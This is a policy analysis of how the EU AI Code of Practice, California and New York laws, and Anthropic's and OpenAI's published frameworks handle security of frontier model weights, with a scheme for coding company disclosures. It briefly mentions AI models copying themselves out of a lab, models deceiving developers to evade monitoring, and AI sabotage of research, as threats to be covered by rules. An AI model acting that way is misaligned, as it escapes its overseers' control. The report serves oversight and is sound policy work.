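Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as an adequate tool for showing compliance with the Act. Signing makes regulation more predictable for a company, because the Commission concentrates on whether it keeps to the Code. But following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so a company could meet all of Commitment 6 and still, in principle, fall short of Article 55.

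Signatories also have some latitude on timing. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the security measures in Commitment 6 as an example of what may take time to implement, and the AI Office will assume good faith if a signatory hasn't finished. The FAQ sets no deadline. It justifies the leniency on the grounds that the Code had only just come out, in July 2025, and that justification weakens as the Code gets older. Signatories can also withdraw from the Code at any time.

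### Who has signed

In September 2026 the Commission's list of signatories had 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Separately, xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

Many of the others are smaller firms, such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. The safety and security chapter is optional for a company that isn't developing a model with systemic risk and doesn't intend to. The list doesn't show which of the smaller firms accepted that chapter, so the number of companies that send the AI Office security information under the Code is probably well below 21.

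A company that doesn't sign still has to meet Article 55. It must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code's measures. The European Commission warns that it may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* adds that the Code informs how the Commission assesses these alternative approaches, so a company can't entirely escape the Code's standard by refusing to sign.

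That gap analysis would show only where a company's controls fall short of the Code's standard, and a company can meet most of that standard without any defence against attacks by a state.

### The attacker a signatory must name

Under Commitment 6, a signatory first writes a Security Goal that specifies which attackers it intends its security to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors".

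The Code's glossary defines the outsiders as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. They start with major attack infrastructure but no access to the company. This definition almost exactly matches OC3, RAND's category for crime syndicates.

The glossary's definition of insiders is broader and vaguer. It includes senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, accidental leaks, and AI models that copy themselves to outside systems. It specifies no budget or level of skill. A company that promises to protect against insiders could therefore mean a careless employee or an engineer whom a foreign intelligence service has paid for years.

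Commitment 6 does not expressly require signatories to plan for attacks by states. Samwald and colleagues presumably considered such attacks, since they defined "non-state" attackers, but they left states to be covered by the phrase "other expected threat actors".

This phrase arguably obliges a leading lab to name states anyway. The lab has to consider its models' current and expected capabilities, and it could hardly claim not to expect foreign intelligence services to want its models. By its own terms, the Code should also be read in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

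Commitment 6 exists to keep the systemic risks from theft acceptable, and theft by a government can add to those risks. Large-scale cyberattacks are one of four systemic risks that every signatory has to assess, and a government's hackers are an obvious group to use a stolen model for them. A lawyer could argue the opposite, since a government that steals a model to save on training costs and then keeps it to itself may not add much to the risk of a biological attack by terrorists. That argument is weak because it leaves out cyberattacks.

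The bigger problem is that the Code gives companies a reason to set a weak security goal. A signatory must have security measures that meet its own goal and explain to the AI Office how they do so. If the goal is to withstand a top-priority state operation, the signatory commits itself to something that RAND described as impossible in 2024. A goal of withstanding attacks by ten criminals and its own staff is much easier to meet.

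Commitment 4, however, discourages modest Security Goals, at least for dangerous models. Before releasing a model, a signatory must justify accepting the systemic risks, with a safety margin that accounts for security measures failing. If the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, a company that had left state attackers out of its Security Goal would have a harder time writing that justification. The AI Office could then tell the company that its goal was too modest. How often this happens depends on how closely officials read the justification.

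Even companies that name states as attackers can describe very different levels of capability. "State-linked hacking groups" might be no stronger than OC3, while "most standard operations by leading cyber powers" would be OC4. The Code gives a budget and a headcount only for the non-state attacker, so companies define state attackers themselves. That definition is the part of the Security Goal that matters most for measuring the gap between a company's security and a state's capabilities.

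### Twenty-five objectives

Appendix 4 of the Code lists what a signatory has to do to meet its goal. It has 25 objectives in five groups and pairs each objective with one or more measures.

| Group | Objectives | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| General security | 4 | Multifactor logins; email filtering; a guest network separate from the work network |
| Protection of unreleased weights | 6 | A registry of every device and location that holds a copy; 256-bit encryption; inspections of data centres for unauthorised people or devices |
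| Access to weights through software | 4 | Checks at least every six months on which people and programs have access; limits on how fast data can come out |
| Insider threats | 4 | Background checks; sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out; checks for tampering in training data |
| Assurance | 7 | Red-teaming, in which testers attack the company; payments to outsiders who find bugs; integrity tests for staff |

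The Code avoids several of the doubts about the American laws. It also uses the word "unreleased", but a signatory must protect a model's weights until it publishes them for download or securely deletes them, so a model sold through an interface, like model B in the earlier example, is clearly covered. The Code covers unauthorised access as well as theft, applies while a model is still in training, and addresses poisoned training data. It contains little on research know-how, so a company that guards its weights well could still leave its research ideas poorly protected.

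The list also gives every signatory the same questions, which the 17 words in the state laws don't do, so a company that is proud of its software security can't leave out the security of its buildings and staff.

Companies have much more freedom in how they answer. Only two of the 25 items contain a number, the ones on 256-bit encryption and six-monthly access checks. Under one item, companies must limit how many people have the less restricted kind of access to weights, but it sets no maximum, although RAND's experts disagreed strongly about what that number should be. Five items apply only "as appropriate", including outside security reviews, red-teaming and confidential computing. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for managing systemic risk, so the phrase doesn't make these items optional, but the company is the first to judge what is appropriate.

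A signatory may also replace any listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective, for example because its systems work differently. This is sensible because a fixed list of security measures goes out of date quickly. Signatories may also phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable.

A company could do everything in Appendix 4 and still fall well short of SL5. The appendix does not require companies to keep weights on a network with no outside connection, or to use hardware to limit how fast data can leave. These omissions are unsurprising, since the only outside attacker the Code defines is a ten-person criminal operation.

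### When a better model is free to download

Commitment 6 doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. If a lab starts selling a model in January and another company publishes the weights of a more capable one in September, the lab's model is exempt from September on. The exemption mostly makes sense, because few spies would risk an operation to steal a model worse than one they could download for free.

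The Code is less clear about when a model counts as inferior. A lab's model might be worse than the downloadable one at programming but better at biology. The Code doesn't specify whether a model has to be worse at everything or only overall, or which tests to use for the comparison.

The exemption also removes protection against tampering, where the reasoning behind it doesn't hold. If an attacker secretly changes a model that millions of people use, it hardly matters to those users that a better one is available elsewhere. The exemption probably makes little difference for a leading lab, since the Code still covers its newer models, which run on much the same systems. But a company a few months behind the best downloadable model could have all of its models exempted. It would still have its duty under Article 55 but would no longer need a Security Goal.

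### What the AI Office gets to read

The main source of security information is the Model Report, which a signatory has to give the AI Office by the time it places a model on the EU market. Under Measure 7.3(3), the report must describe:

- the Security Goal
- all the security measures the company has implemented
- how these measures meet the goal, including how far they align with international standards or other guidance
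- why any substitutes for the measures in Appendix 4 achieve the same objectives

Samwald and colleagues give RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* as an example of guidance, but a company could instead choose ISO 27001, an international standard for how an organisation manages information security. If every signatory compared its measures with RAND's benchmarks, the AI Office could compare the companies on one scale. ISO 27001 doesn't grade companies by the attacker they could stop, so if one company reported "SL3 for most measures" and another "certified to ISO 27001", an official couldn't convert one into the other without going through the individual measures.

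In the Model Report, a signatory must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, and any new security measures it plans for future versions and more advanced models. This could help the AI Office tell a company that is working towards SL5 from one that has stopped at SL3.

Measure 7.4 adds any available reports from outside security reviews. There may not be many, because the Code calls for outside reviews where a company's internal expertise is inadequate, and a lab with a strong security team could argue that it doesn't need one. The company has to hand over a report only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and the reviewer decides whether to publish the findings.

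The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, unless national security laws that bind the company require them. This is much stricter than the American rules on redaction, since a company can't redact its security plans just because it considers them sensitive. Under the exception, though, an American lab that had worked with US intelligence agencies on its defences might have to withhold the measures most relevant to stopping another state.

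The security information can also arrive late. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days after the deadline, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must explain why the risks are acceptable but can omit the security section. The AI Office could therefore wait three weeks after a model's release to learn how the company protects it.

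For its most capable models, a signatory has to send an updated report at least every six months, with a log of the changes. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources haven't changed. That exception makes sense for tests of what the model can do, but less for security, because attackers improve even when the model stays the same. If a company learns that its defences have become much less effective, it has to reassess its Safety and Security Framework, the Code's equivalent of a frontier AI framework, and might have to update the Model Report too, but a decline it hasn't noticed triggers neither.

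The AI Office also receives the full Framework within five business days of the company approving it, but the Framework only has to describe security at a high level. Officials can ask for records of the measures and key decisions behind the company's risk management. The Code also requires the company to keep detailed descriptions of several things ready for the AI Office, including the model's architecture and its safety measures, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, but not its security measures. The omission may be an oversight, or the drafters may have thought it unwise to have every company write a detailed guide to its own defences.

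Models that a company keeps for its own use are harder for the AI Office to track. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. Commitment 6 would then require the company to protect them. But the Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, so a lab could use its strongest model internally for a year without having to send a report on it. During that year, the AI Office would have to rely on the Framework, the descriptions of future plans in earlier Model Reports, and any information it requested.

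### No figure for spending

Measure 8.2 comes closest to a duty to report on security budgets, but it doesn't require a signatory to give the AI Office a figure. It requires the signatory's management to oversee the allocation of "appropriate" resources to the people responsible for systemic risk, including staff, money, information and computing power, but sets no minimum. The money is also for managing systemic risk as a whole, so a company could double its total by testing its models more thoroughly while spending nothing extra on security.

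The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, explains how to interpret this part of the Code. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which is about who in the company is responsible for what, because that measure most needed clarification. It covers Measure 8.2 in less depth and offers a detailed checklist only for Measure 8.1. Neither the AI Office nor the public can therefore expect to calculate a spending gap from what the Code makes companies report. This matters less than it may seem, because a company's security budget reveals little about its weakest route.

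### What the public gets to read

Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The signatory initially decides whether publication is necessary. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which roughly means that the model is no more capable and brings no materially different risks.

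When a company publishes a summary of a Model Report, it has to include high-level descriptions of its security measures. Measure 10.2 doesn't mention the Security Goal, so the company can leave out which attackers it has planned for. It can also remove anything that would weaken its defences if published or reveal sensitive commercial information. California and New York require a company to describe the character of each redaction. Measure 10.2 doesn't, so a reader who finds one sentence on insider threats can't tell how much the full report says about them.

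OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, serves as both the company's public summary under the Code and its frontier AI framework under SB 53. Its table of security measures has four headings (unreleased weights, interface access, insider threats and assurance) that closely follow the last four groups in Appendix 4. The Code has therefore already influenced what Californians can read. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had suggested in July 2025 that the chapter might shape expectations of AI developers around the world.

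OpenAI's summary omits most of these details. The Code calls for 256-bit encryption and for access checks at least every six months, but the summary mentions only encryption "at rest and in transit" and "regular review". It says the measures serve "the goals described above", which are to protect OpenAI's assets from unauthorised access, disclosure or compromise, but it doesn't specify which attackers it has in mind. OpenAI may well meet or exceed the Code on each of these points, but an outsider can't tell from the summary. A later statement, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), discusses cybersecurity mainly in terms of people misusing the company's models, and doesn't describe how the company protects the weights.

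A company could publish the class of attacker it plans for without explaining how it intends to stop them, which would give a thief little practical help. There is still a reasonable case for keeping the Security Goal private, because a lab that publicly planned only for criminals would tell foreign intelligence services that they were likely to succeed. But a capable service could probably find that out for itself, while customers and legislators have no way to.

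### How well the AI Office can compare companies

| Information | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers the company plans for | The Security Goal | Nothing required |
| Security measures | A description of all of them | A high-level description, after removals, if a summary is necessary |
| Fit with RAND's benchmarks or other guidance | An explanation, against guidance the company chooses | Nothing required |
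| Substitutes for measures in Appendix 4 | A justification for each | Nothing required |
| Outside security reviews | Available reports, subject to confidentiality | Nothing required |
| Planned security measures | A high-level description | Nothing specific required |
| Security spending | No figure required | No figure required |

The AI Office can compare companies' security far better than outsiders can. Two hypothetical companies, Firm A and Firm B, could both publish a summary saying that they encrypt their weights, screen their employees and restrict access to their data centres, even if Firm B neglects personnel and physical security. In their Model Reports, they would have to describe all the measures behind those phrases. An official could then see, for example, that Firm A reinvestigates its engineers every two years, while Firm B only checks their references when it hires them.

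Officials would still have to do much of the comparison themselves, because each company chooses its own wording, level of detail and guidance to compare itself with. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues more generally that the AI Office is enforcing the Act against definitions that are hard to compare and that it has little power over. GovAI found that companies' biological risk evaluations are also hard to compare, because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Security descriptions probably vary at least as much, although Appendix 4 gives officials a common list to start from.

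The AI Office can also ask companies for missing information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. For example, it could ask every signatory how many people can read the raw weights, or which RAND level the signatory claims for each route an attacker might take. Outsiders might never see the answers, because the AI Office must handle them under the Act's confidentiality rules.

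## How to read and compare the security statements firms have published

The AI Office may learn a good deal about how each lab protects its models, but outsiders have to rely on what the labs publish, and each lab chooses its own topics and wording. A reader can partly correct for these differences with what researchers call coding, which means asking the same questions about every document, choosing each answer from a fixed list, and recording the words it was based on.

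### Which documents to collect

A reader comparing firms needs each large frontier developer's current frontier AI framework, any separate document the developer wrote to comply with SB 53, and its latest model card, which OpenAI and Anthropic call a system card. From 2027, New York's list of filers should make it easier to tell which companies to include.

Readers comparing these statements need the version, date and a saved copy of each one, because companies replace them often. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the research organisation METR, listed 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025, with Anthropic's at version 2.2. By July 2026 Anthropic was on version 3.4, its fifth new version of the year.

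Reading one document per company is rarely enough. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements, but it also maintains the voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and writes that the two together describe its practices. The voluntary framework may change soon, since OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

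Anthropic also splits its commitments between two documents. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers SB 53 and other legal duties. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic announced that this framework also covers how it protects model weights. California penalises a company for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, so a promise that Anthropic makes only in the voluntary policy is probably easier to drop.

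Anthropic's policy also commits it to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, which describes the protections in place on a given date, including security, and discusses how well they work. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself against. The latest Risk Report is a better starting point than the policy for learning what Anthropic does now, since the policy is mostly about what the company will do.

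### Eight fields and their values

The values in each row run from the least informative to the most informative.

| Field | Possible values | Also record |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker named | None; insiders only; vague outsiders ("sophisticated attackers"); a defined class, such as organised crime or states | Whether the company claims to stop this attacker, is working towards it, recommends it to others, or excludes the attacker |
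| Level claimed | None; a general certificate; the company's own scale; a RAND level | Whether the level is a present claim, a target or a recommendation |
| Controls listed | None; broad categories ("access controls"); specific measures ("multi-party approval"); measures with numbers | Whether they are in place or planned |
| Assets covered | None; some weights; all unpublished weights; weights and research know-how | Whether models in internal use count |
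| Trigger for tighter security | None; a trigger with no set response; a trigger with a set level or list of controls | What sets it off |
| Outside review | None; a certificate or procedural audit; attack tests by outsiders; attack tests with published findings | Who does it |
| Admitted shortfalls | None; a general caveat; a specific weakness | Any date for fixing it |
| Redactions | None marked; marked; marked with a reason | Which subject the missing text is about |

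The attacker field needs its second column because a company may mention states either to claim that it is secure against them ("We can stop most state attacks") or to exclude them from its standard ("State attacks are outside our standard").

Companies also describe plans in language that readers can easily mistake for a description of current practice. On its policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) keeps a list of 17 security controls from October 2024. The list includes fake model weights to catch intruders, and a rule that anyone who wants temporary access to the real weights needs a hardware key and a colleague's approval. These measures are specific and reveal more than most of what companies publish. But Anthropic called the descriptions non-binding and wrote that "many" of the measures were already in place, without saying which. The right code for the list is therefore "specific measures,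 planned".

The choice of verb also affects how a statement should be coded. OpenAI includes "detailed logging" among its protections for unreleased weights, which is a statement of practice. For people who use the weights through an interface, it says that the granting of access "may be monitored and logged", which leaves OpenAI free not to do so. When a phrase could support two codes, a coder should choose the less informative one and keep the quotation, so that someone who disagrees can change the code.

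Finally, a blank means only that the company didn't write about the subject. It should never go into the table as "no".

### Anthropic and OpenAI, coded

The table applies the scheme to Anthropic's voluntary policy and OpenAI's legal framework. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, the two companies' system cards, and the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would each get their own column.

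| Field | Anthropic, policy version 3.4, July 2026 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker named | States, as a recommendation to the industry ("top-tier states") and a research aim ("the world's best-resourced attackers") | Insiders only ("Insider threats") |
| Level claimed | Its own scale ("ASL-3 protections"); RAND's SL4 only as a recommendation | A general certificate ("ISO 27001 certification") |
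| Controls listed | Broad categories ("a number of noteworthy security controls") | Specific measures, no numbers ("multi-party approval, and detailed logging") |
| Assets covered | Weights ("theft of model weights"); no mention of protecting research know-how | Weights and data ("model weights, training data, and customer data"); no mention of research know-how |
| Trigger for tighter security | Dangerous capabilities, with no set level above the present one ("at least as strong as our ASL-3 protections") | None here |
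| Outside review | Of Risk Reports, compulsory only in some cases; a yearly audit of "procedural compliance" | Certificates and attack tests, no findings ("red teaming, penetration testing") |
| Admitted shortfalls | A general caveat ("we cannot make guarantees") | None about security |
| Redactions | None marked in the policy; a promise to mark them in Risk Reports ("the existence of each redaction") | None marked, but the list of measures is "non-exhaustive" |

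Neither company claims in these documents that it can stop an attack by a state. OpenAI mentions "network, device, and personnel risks", but these are routes of attack and don't show which attackers it can stop, since an amateur and an intelligence service might both attack through the network.

Anthropic's position on state attackers is spread over several documents. Its policy has a table with one column for what Anthropic plans to do and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. RAND's SL4 appears only in the industry column, which Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following. A reader who only searched the document for "SL4" could easily credit Anthropic with a level it hasn't claimed.

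Anthropic also limits its recommendation to attackers that are not bound by a credible safety regime covering the whole industry, and would set security against the strongest plausible one. If a rival country joined such a regime, its spies would no longer count as a threat under the recommendation. Even a company that followed the recommendation would be one level below the security needed against a top-priority state operation.

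Anthropic promises to maintain "ASL-3 protections" for its own models. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, the company's own scale. Version 3.4 of its policy doesn't restate which attackers level 3 is meant to stop, but in the 2025 versions the security standard covered criminal gangs, corporate spies, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for instance with new hacking techniques or a recruited employee. Anthropic argued that the models in question shouldn't make such attackers much more dangerous than they already were.

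Anthropic names state attackers and excludes the ones that matter most here from the standard it says it still meets or exceeds. OpenAI doesn't name state attackers. Anthropic's statement is more useful because readers can see from it what the standard leaves out, but it doesn't follow that OpenAI would do any worse against a state.

### Triggers, reviews and what gets left out

A trigger is a promise of the form "if our models can do X, we will protect them to level Y". Anthropic specifies the capabilities but doesn't commit to a security level for each. One of its thresholds is a model that could replace a scarce expert in developing new chemical or biological weapons. The industry recommendation for that threshold is roughly SL4, but Anthropic's own plan is to keep protection at least as strong as it has now and apply it to a wider set of uses. Another threshold is a model that automates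 AI research. Anthropic's plan for that threshold includes completing "moonshot" research projects on security and keeping central logs of all critical development work. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of launching the moonshot projects. Launching them is progress on research, so a coder shouldn't record it as a control.

OpenAI's legal framework sets out three tiers of danger for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control, but none yet for harmful manipulation. The tiers inform whether OpenAI deploys a model and with which safeguards, but the framework doesn't link any of them to tighter security for the weights. OpenAI's voluntary framework does link capability levels to security. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, a model that reaches "High"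 capability in biology and chemistry, in cyber offence or in AI self-improvement triggers security controls, while OpenAI had yet to specify its response to the more dangerous "Critical" level. Someone who coded OpenAI from its legal framework alone would wrongly record that it has no such link.

Outside reviews need the same careful reading, because a company can choose what the reviewers examine. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and is too redacted for the public to judge the risk. The reviewer must have experience testing AI models for dangerous capabilities and tendencies. Anthropic doesn't require experience in computer security, though it may split a report between reviewers with different expertise.

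OpenAI's reviews are more directly about security. They include penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, and a SOC 2 Type II audit, in which an accounting firm checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. In November 2026 OpenAI also announced that a security firm, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own defences. But OpenAI was only announcing the test, and its framework contains no findings from earlier ones. Apart from the names of standards, the only number in its table of security measures is "27/7/365" incident response, presumably a misprint for "24/7/365".

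Findings sometimes appear outside the frameworks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. This counts as an attack test with published findings, but a coding based on frameworks alone would miss it.

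Charnock and colleagues also point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what companies should disclose about models they use internally, so the assets field is often hard to fill in. OpenAI writes that its processes for assessing and mitigating risk apply to models it has deployed externally, "and in some cases internally". Its security section describes protection for "unreleased" weights, which ought to include a model that only staff can use. It would be odd for OpenAI to leave out its newest model, but the document is not explicit. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose roughly how many employees can use such models and how senior they are. That would give outsiders one of the numbers that neither company provides, though employees who can use a model may not have access to its weights.

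The redactions field is easy to misread. OpenAI's framework has no blacked-out passages, but its "non-exhaustive" list leaves items out by design and doesn't show how many. A Risk Report with many marked redactions could therefore reveal more. Anthropic must also share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version misleads.

### What the scoring studies measured

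Several groups have already scored companies on documents like these. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a score, their reasoning and supporting quotations for each of the 780 resulting judgements. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have improved a lot by copying each other.

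The study covers security against theft under risk treatment, where the median score was 21 percent. That part also covers safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe, so the median doesn't measure security alone. The study also warns that it scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that companies may not do what they have written. A well-defended company could therefore score low if its document contains few commitments.

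*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct figure for model weights. In 2023 and 2024 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one on protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights". (California's legislators used only "unreleased". Writing "proprietary or unreleased" would have left less doubt about models that a company sells without publishing the weights.) Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what 16 companies had themselves published by the end of 2024.

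The average score was 53 percent across all the commitments but 17 percent for weight security, on which 11 companies got zero. Each company could earn three points on weight security, for its cybersecurity practices, an insider threat programme and limits on which staff have access. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned the only 8 points out of a possible 48. The weight security average is fragile because one more point for any company would have raised it by about two percentage points.

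A zero in this study means the search did not find sufficient published evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies had promised to protect their weights, not to publish how, and that companies might withhold those details for security reasons. They also question whether the commitment suited every signatory, since some hardly develop models.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, but the two years aren't strictly comparable because the researchers changed the indicators and the set of companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The main findings concern training data, computing power and how people use the models, and have little bearing on theft. Companies that had signed the EU Code scored slightly higher, mostly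 because they published more on matters such as usage policies.

In the last of these studies, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) matched passages from the documents of more than a dozen companies to the measures in the Code's third draft, but gave no scores. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies, which helps to show that the drafters weren't asking for anything unusual. But a relevant passage may fall well short of what a measure requires, and Stelling, Yang and colleagues write that their mapping doesn't indicate legal compliance. The mapping also predates the final Code, whose commitments are numbered differently.

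All of this evidence is from 2025 or earlier, and the documents have changed substantially since. Anthropic has rewritten its policy, and OpenAI has published a framework organised around the Code's security headings. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

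Fuller frameworks will probably raise some of the old scores without making any firm's model weights harder to steal. OpenAI's 2026 framework mentions encryption, monitoring staff for unusual activity, and limiting access to authorised personnel. That looks like enough to earn all three of Wang and colleagues' points for weight security. State law now requires large developers to write about these subjects, so a repeat of the study could report a large improvement in weight security when only the documentation had improved.

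### Fuller disclosure is not better security

A firm can score very differently on openness and security. IBM received the highest score in the history of the transparency index but a zero for weight security in the White House study. Neither result shows whether a spy could get into IBM. Its flagship models are also open, so those models have few secret weights to steal.

A company can also fail to earn a point for something it does. On the transparency index, OpenAI earned the indicator for AI bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find flaws, and Anthropic did not. Yet Anthropic's 2026 policy refers to its "established bug bounty programs". Perhaps these programmes didn't fit the index's definition, or perhaps Anthropic hadn't published enough about them.

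Published statements are better evidence of the security measures a firm has than of the ones it lacks. If OpenAI's statement that it uses multi-party approval is true, then for at least some kinds of access, one employee acting alone should not be enough. OpenAI may also have protections it hasn't published. Anthropic planned to plant fake model weights as a trap, and OpenAI's framework doesn't mention any, but a company with such traps has an obvious reason not to advertise them. Counting the measures each company lists would therefore favor the company that discloses more of them, even if its security is no better.

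The eight codes shouldn't be added into a total. A company could get a high total by admitting a specific weakness, marking all its redactions and naming the attackers it can't stop. Those are good things to publish, but a company that published them might also be the easiest to steal from.

### When a company edits its promise

Comparing two versions of one company's document can lead to a different mistake. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic released version 2.2 of its policy, which changed a footnote about which insiders its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

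The old exclusion applied only to people who were both highly skilled and working for a state. After the change, meeting either condition was enough, so the standard no longer covered an expert engineer who stole the weights for personal profit or an ordinary employee blackmailed by a foreign intelligence service.

In the policy's changelog, Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangers the standard was meant to address. The first danger was that a model might help many people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic argued that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to answer forbidden questions, than through theft, and that the few employees able to steal a model didn't change the risk much. The second danger was that AI systems might sabotage the company's own research, which generally doesn't require stealing weights.

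The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable but incomplete. An insider who posted the weights online would also give many people a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could fix a jailbreak but couldn't take back the weights. How much that matters depends on how likely such a leak is, and Anthropic gave no estimate. The reasons also don't cover a government that wants the model in order to catch up in AI, because the standard wasn't designed to prevent that harm. For someone measuring how far a lab's security falls short of stopping a state, the revision mostly shows that "ASL-3" was never the right standard to use.

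In the same month, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that the company was applying the standard for the first time, to its new model Claude Opus 4. A sceptic could suspect that Anthropic weakened the standard because it would soon have to meet it. That may be right, but the published documents can't show it.

Comparing the wording before and after the edit can show that a claim to meet ASL-3 security meant less on 15 May than on 13 May, but not that Anthropic's defences got weaker. Editing a footnote doesn't itself change monitoring or access. If two people had to approve access to the weights before the edit, nothing in the new wording removed that rule. A coder should therefore change the entry for the attacker and keep the entry for controls as it was.

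The February 2026 rewrite calls for the same treatment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. It now argues that some of its old commitments only make sense if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind more careless rivals. Anthropic therefore moved its more ambitious protections into its recommendations for the industry. This was a large change in what it had promised, but it didn't in itself make Anthropic's servers easier to break into.

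Weaker promises may still lead to weaker security later, because a security team that no longer has to stop a certain attacker will find it harder to get money for doing so. But a reader would need a description of the controls themselves to tell whether this has happened. Anthropic has promised to report noteworthy changes in its protections, including temporary ones, in its next Risk Report, so readers can check there whether its practice changed after its wording did.

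## What incident reports can and cannot show

Frameworks and Risk Reports describe a company's defences, but a real attack tests them. If spies steal a company's model weights, its security was too weak to stop them, however good its documents looked. Reports of thefts could therefore show outsiders part of the outcome gap, which they can't otherwise observe. This depends on which thefts the company must report and whether it notices them.

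### When a theft counts

California and New York require frontier developers to report every "critical safety incident". Both states define the term with the same four categories, and so does Illinois, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury"
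- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the first category mentions theft, and it applies only if the theft leads to someone's death or injury. If a foreign state copies a lab's best model and uses it for research without injuring anyone, the lab doesn't have to report the theft, even if it detects it as it happens.

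The second category adds little information about theft. Stealing a leading model could cost its owner more than $1 billion, but under the states' definition of catastrophic risk, the harm has to come from something the model itself does, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A spy copying the model wouldn't meet that test. A model that copied itself out of the lab might, because it would be evading its developer's control. The resulting loss could also count, since both laws include intangible property, but a fall in the value of the company's shares would not.

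The part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers uses a wider definition, under which a theft of weights also counts if it results in "damage to, or loss of, property". That definition only helps to determine which employees the law protects. Because the California Legislature included property there but not in the reporting duty, a court could reasonably infer that it left property out on purpose. Even under the wider definition, a company could argue that it had lost no property, because it still had its own copy of the weights.

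The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* looks much broader, because it covers breaches even if nobody is hurt. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and the Code gives exfiltration of model weights as an example. Its glossary defines exfiltration as access to or transfer of the weights, or associated assets, from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorised actor.

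### Whether theft alone is a serious incident

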